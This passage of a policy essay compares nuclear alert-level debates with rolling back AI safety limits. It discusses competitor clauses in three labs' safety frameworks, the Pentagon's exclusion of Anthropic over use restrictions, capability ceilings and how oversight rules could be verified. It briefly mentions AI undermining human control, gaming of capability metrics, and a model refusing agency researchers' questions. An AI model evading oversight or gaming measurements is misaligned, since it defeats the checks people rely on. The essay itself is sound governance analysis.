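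American policy does not require the president to launch on warning, as the Future of Life Institute notes, but keeping the option means keeping the missiles on alert. Some officials doubted the option was worth having. William Odom, a military adviser in the Carter White House, pointed out that missiles launched under attack would hit "empty Soviet silos" and recommended dropping the plan. His superiors ignored the advice, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

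*Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counted nearly 2,000 warheads worldwide ready for use at short notice. It called the reasoning for keeping them on alert circular: "forces are on alert because there are forces on alert". Such reasoning can make an alert permanent, because each side waits for the other to stand down first.

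Barack Obama promised during his campaign to work with Russia to take both countries' missiles off "hair-trigger alert". But according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organization, his administration decided in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review to keep American missiles on alert. It concluded that lowering the alert level could give an adversary an incentive to attack before "re-alerting" was complete.

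### The race to restore readiness

Suppose two states have taken their missiles off alert and a crisis begins. State A needs 12 hours to restore its missiles and state B needs 36. If both start at once, A will have a full day in which its missiles are ready and B's are not, and it may be tempted to strike during that day. B knows this, so it has a reason to start early, perhaps in secret. A therefore has a reason to treat any activity at B's silos as a sign that B has started. In this case, taking the missiles off alert would have made a deliberate war more likely in a crisis, even though it reduced the risk of an accidental one in quiet years.

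The Future of Life Institute calls this race a myth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations* reports that Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked for the Russian General Staff, and his co-authors also concluded that both countries could significantly lower their alert levels without creating such instability.

Whether they are right depends largely on submarines. Suppose B has 400 single-warhead missiles on land and 400 warheads on submarines at sea. If A strikes during its day of advantage and destroys 95% of the land-based missiles, B still has 420 warheads to fire back. It might have had 800 if every missile had been on alert. But if 800 warheads would deter A, 420 almost certainly would too. The race is dangerous mainly for a country that has no secure force in reserve, or that takes its submarines off alert along with its land-based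 missiles.

But submarines deter an attack only if someone can order them to fire. Blair warned that the submarines might survive for months while the American command network collapsed within minutes or hours. He wanted the United States both to give up launching on warning and to build a command system that could survive an attack. Without such a system, a president might feel almost as much pressure to act early as before.

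Defenders of lower alert can also reply that the race already exists. When missiles are on alert, leaders who fear a first strike have minutes to respond, whereas restoring readiness would take hours or days, giving them time to talk or discover a mistake. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "De-Alerting" and Effective Decision Time*, by the former American official Christopher Ford, traces the disagreement to different fears. Critics of high alert worry most about an unintended launch, while its supporters worry more about deliberate aggression and think the option to launch on warning helps deter it. Either could lead to nuclear war, so the choice depends on comparing two small probabilities that nobody can measure.

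The United States raised its readiness sharply in 1962, and again in 1973 during a war in the Middle East, when the Soviet Union was also raising its own. Neither side struck, so visible preparations do not always set off an attack. The 1973 episode shows no more than that, because many missiles were already on alert and neither government had a day's lead to exploit.

### After the last treaty

In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired without a successor. The United States kept 400 Minuteman III missiles on alert in silos, each with one warhead. According to Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*, the Air Force said it was ready to put more warheads on these missiles and to restore nuclear equipment to the 30 B-52s that it had converted to carry only conventional weapons. The government had not decided to do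 either.

Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* explains that rearming the bombers would mean replacing wiring, connection boxes and the switches for nuclear codes, and that some missiles would need new mountings to carry several warheads. It also reports that Russia had decided to stay within the old limits on deployed warheads. Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), which summarizes an annual estimate by American researchers, puts the American reserve at about 1,930 warheads, kept in case of technical or political surprises.

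These preparations concern how many weapons the United States could use, not how quickly it could launch them, and the bombers were still off routine alert. The 1991 stand-down had therefore outlasted the friendly relations that helped produce it. One likely reason is that Russia gained so little from it. Another is that the United States could always reverse it, so leaders who became more worried about Russia had less need to put the bombers back on alert in advance.

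### Permissions that nobody can photograph

An unarmed bomber looks different from one that is ready to take off, and loading its weapons takes time. An AI agent's approval rule is only a software setting, so it can be changed quickly and without any visible sign.

The closest nuclear parallel is the 1994 pledge by Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. *Menace* (2002), an analysis of the debate over nuclear alert, reports that critics called the pledge hollow because crews could retarget the missiles in seconds. If two states promised to restrict the AI they use for cyberattacks, each would have the same reason to doubt the other's promise. If one state went first, its rival might not reciprocate as Gorbachev did, because it would see no restriction to match.

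Quick restoration would at least shorten the race to restore readiness. If one state needs two seconds to lift its limits and the other needs five, the faster one gains three seconds instead of a day. People would usually need much longer than that to notice an attack and decide to lift the limits. Hugging Face's intruder, for example, had most of a weekend to act. The larger advantage would therefore go to whichever state recognized the crisis first.

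Blair's worry about command systems applies here too. An attacker who expects the grid company to restore its emergency grant may first disable the account or network the head of operations would use to do it. The company would then be stuck with the old limits, however quickly it had restored the grant in drills. A physical switch in the control room, separate from the network the agent protects, would make this attack much harder.

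States could try to make AI permissions more like bombers. They could keep attack tools on disconnected machines in sealed storage, so that restoring them took hours and inspectors could check the seals. But a state can copy a program and keep the copy in another building, which it cannot do with a bomber. The delay also makes sense only for tools that can attack other countries' networks. The grid company's permission threatens no rival, so it can stay easy to restore.

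## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind govern when each company may develop or release a dangerous model and which safeguards it needs first, including refusals. All three leave the company room to weaken its own safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. None clearly promises to restore the old safeguards when the rival improves, though parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks support doing so.

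### OpenAI's competitor clause

The most explicit clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May was still the foundation of its approach. The framework covers models that could contribute to severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another company has developed or released such a model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own requirements in the same area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other company and share information to prove it.

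The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides and can act without the group, but the board can reverse the decision.

The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards later, but the duty to stay more protective than the rival might have that effect. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival's rate 4, so OpenAI drops to 5. The rival later improves to 7. If the duty lasts as long as the exception, OpenAI would have to rise above 7. If the duty applies only on the day of the change, OpenAI could stay at 5. If the rival's model were open-weight, the reason for the exception would remain even if the rival became more careful.

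Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI introduced it. But in August 2026, OpenAI used the framework to tighten its limits. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It did not halt all further development of the model. The framework calls for that step when a model has definitely reached the Critical level, and the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

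### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic loosened its safety policy before any rival had forced it to. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, some of these recommendations had been unilateral commitments. Anthropic still commits to keeping at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do.

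Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". As in the 2022 review of Cyber Command's authority, expecting a penalty was enough to influence the decision.

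An appendix lists cases in which competitors' conduct would make Anthropic stricter. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their safeguards, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

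Of the clauses in the three frameworks, the promise to match careful competitors comes closest to restoring limits. But one secretive or careless company can keep it from applying. If Anthropic has an independent 90% chance of getting strong evidence about each of five competitors, it has only a 59% chance of getting strong evidence about all five.

Anthropic has stricter rules than OpenAI about who must approve citing a competitor as a reason to go ahead. Normally the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve its risk reports. If a decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. When Anthropic uses this argument while the risk across the industry is high, it must also publish how its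 models and safeguards compare with its competitors'.

### Google's case-by-case judgment

Google DeepMind considers competitors in its ordinary decisions, so its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no separate clause for them. Under the framework, if similar public models have few safeguards, that counts in favor of releasing a model that could help with a cyberattack, because the release would add little risk. Google can also accept weaker protection against theft of a model if that protection at least matches what others use for similar models.

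Google does not include competitors among the factors it lists for releasing AI that can speed up AI research. One danger of such AI is that it could itself undermine human control. The omission makes sense because a rival's careless release may give attackers the same help that Google's model would, but it doesn't make Google's own AI any less likely to undermine human control.

Google leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function" and doesn't promise to announce when a rival's conduct affected the decision. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticizes Google's reliance on internal judgment.

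| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can weaken the limits | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Losing a clear lead, or high risk from other companies' models | Similar public models with weaker safeguards |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Chief executive and safety officer, plus the board and Trust if the comparison with rivals is decisive | An unnamed internal body |
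| What the company must publish | The change, and evidence that it is still more protective | A comparison with competitors | Nothing specific to rivals |
| What restores the limits | No explicit clause | Strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk | No clause, though Google assesses each new frontier model afresh |

All three companies can therefore consider *marginal* risk, the danger their own model adds to what already exists. Suppose an unprotected open-weight model creates a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each similar model adds half a percentage point. Five companies could each conclude that their own release changes little, but together they would raise the chance to 7.5%. The same reasoning discourages each company from restoring its safeguards, since doing so alone would lower the risk by only half a point and might lose it customers. If all five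 restored them, the risk would fall by 2.5 points. OpenAI's condition about overall risk prevents this problem only if OpenAI counts the risk that other companies will add by reasoning the same way.

### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

Anthropic refused to relax its limits on military use in the same month that it loosened its scaling policy. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. OpenAI says it accepted use for all lawful purposes, with wording against use in autonomous weapons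 where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

On March 3, Defense Secretary Hegseth excluded Anthropic from Pentagon supply chains under two laws, and courts have reached opposite conclusions about his use of them. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the Pentagon's use of one law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority read this law as not requiring a bad motive. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a violation of its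 terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to work during a military operation.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18. Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

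For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes.

### A penalty, but from the customer

Anthropic lost because its customer, the Pentagon, wanted something Anthropic would not sell, and OpenAI was willing to sell more of it. The loss is not a rollback penalty in the strict sense, because Anthropic kept limits it had never agreed to lift. Nor was it caused by an attacker or a rival's AI defeating Anthropic's AI.

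But the Pentagon did much more than take its business elsewhere. Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times the value of the contract, according to the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in a large figure because it is suing over the harm, but if this one is roughly right, most of the harm came from the government's punishment rather than the lost contract. A government can make limits expensive even when they leave nobody open to attack. It can also punish a company for lacking them, as it did when it made Anthropic suspend two models in June.

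The appeals ruling could make it harder for a developer to restore safety limits after lifting them in an emergency. If a developer lifted its limits for the military during a cyberattack and restored them a month later, its AI would suddenly refuse work it had been doing, which is the kind of unreliability that worried the majority. The developer could write the end of the exception into the contract from the start, so that the Pentagon could not claim to have been surprised. That may not be enough, since Anthropic had also been open about its restrictions.

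The dispute is also evidence that a company penalized for its limits does not necessarily abandon them. Anthropic has kept its two limits for nine months despite a severe penalty, although it could have ended the dispute by giving way. But it had many other customers, and a company that depended on military contracts might have decided differently.

### A shared ceiling on what AI can do

If several rivals accepted the same limits at once, none would have to choose between its safeguards and its market. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

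They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each possible next word. If it always gives the correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. Companies might agree, for instance, that no model may score below 3 on a secret set of texts until an examiner has approved the safeguards.

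Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that relying on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards models for succeeding at tasks. Two models might predict text equally well even though one had practiced breaking into networks for far longer.

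An inspector who knew only a developer's chips and electricity use could badly misjudge what its models can do. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used for training.

Even with a perfect measure, an agreed ceiling would limit what a model can do, not what its owner lets it do. Two power companies could use the same model below the ceiling, one with human approval and the other without. But a ceiling could still make rollback less risky. If no participant's AI can be far ahead, a state that restores its limits has less to lose from a rival that doesn't. In the game between two rivals, this would reduce the payoff of 4 for being the only unrestricted side. If that payoff fell below 3, the game would become a stag hunt.

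The proposal would also fit the existing frameworks. If every company had to prove its safeguards before passing a limit, Anthropic might get the evidence that obliges it to match careful competitors, and OpenAI would lose its excuse for weakening its safeguards, since its rivals would have comparable ones.

### The Manchester Compact

Companies cannot make promises for armies and intelligence agencies, which have the strongest reasons to keep their AI unrestricted. On the same day as the OpenAI proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent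 checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the compact could reach the governments whose rivalry matters most.

Human oversight is the subject closest to the grid company's approval rule. The compact would help rivals restore limits together if it required a person to approve certain actions by AI, such as disrupting another country's network, and let governments suspend the rule only for a fixed period. So far the compact is a plan to negotiate. A general principle would achieve much less than a specific rule, because a government could agree that humans must stay in control and then appoint one officer to supervise 1,000 agents, with a button to stop them all.

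### What someone would have to check

Checking agreed limits on models takes different evidence from checking agreed limits on permissions. An examiner can test a model's abilities and try to get around its refusals. To check an approval rule, the examiner needs records of what the AI did and who approved it. If 5% of an agent's important actions had no approval, a random sample of 60 important actions would include at least one unapproved action about 95% of the time. The examiner would also need a reliable list of the agents in use, because the operator could run another agent that kept no records.

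Anthropic's policy offers a partial model for choosing the examiner. If a risk report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, outside reviewers must see an almost complete version and publish their opinion. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. An agreement between rivals would need examiners whom all the companies trusted. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually judge every relevant developer's safety arguments.

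A credible common regime could also save the companies money. Anthropic's recommendations call for very strong security against theft of the most capable models, but developers under such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another.

States would be much harder to inspect, because records of cyber operations reveal targets and methods. They could start by exchanging visits to civilian systems such as power grids, or take reciprocal steps as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991, but neither approach would show what a military cyber unit was doing.

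### Outsiders and open-weight models

An agreement would not bind developers that refused to sign it. If the leading companies stopped at an agreed level of capability and outsiders kept their pace, the recent lag of open-weight models in cyber ability suggests that one would reach the same level in about six months. Outsiders might slow down without stronger models to learn from, but the companies could hardly rely on that.

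A single company that never signed could begin to undo the agreement, because the competitor clauses could release OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from part of their promises. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards in the area concerned, Google could count the outsider's model as a reason to release its own, and Anthropic could no longer assume that all its competitors had contained the risk.

OpenAI's clause is usefully limited to the area in which the rival is careless. An open-weight model that is good at hacking could justify refusing fewer requests about software flaws, but not helping with pathogens. An agreement could adopt this limit and also have each exception lapse after six months unless the examiners found that defenders still needed it.

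Attackers would use a non-signatory's model whatever the signatories agreed to, so the agreement could be limited to AI that acts on other people's networks. It would cover less, but a power company under attack could still use AI freely on its own network, so it would have no reason to want its government to withdraw.
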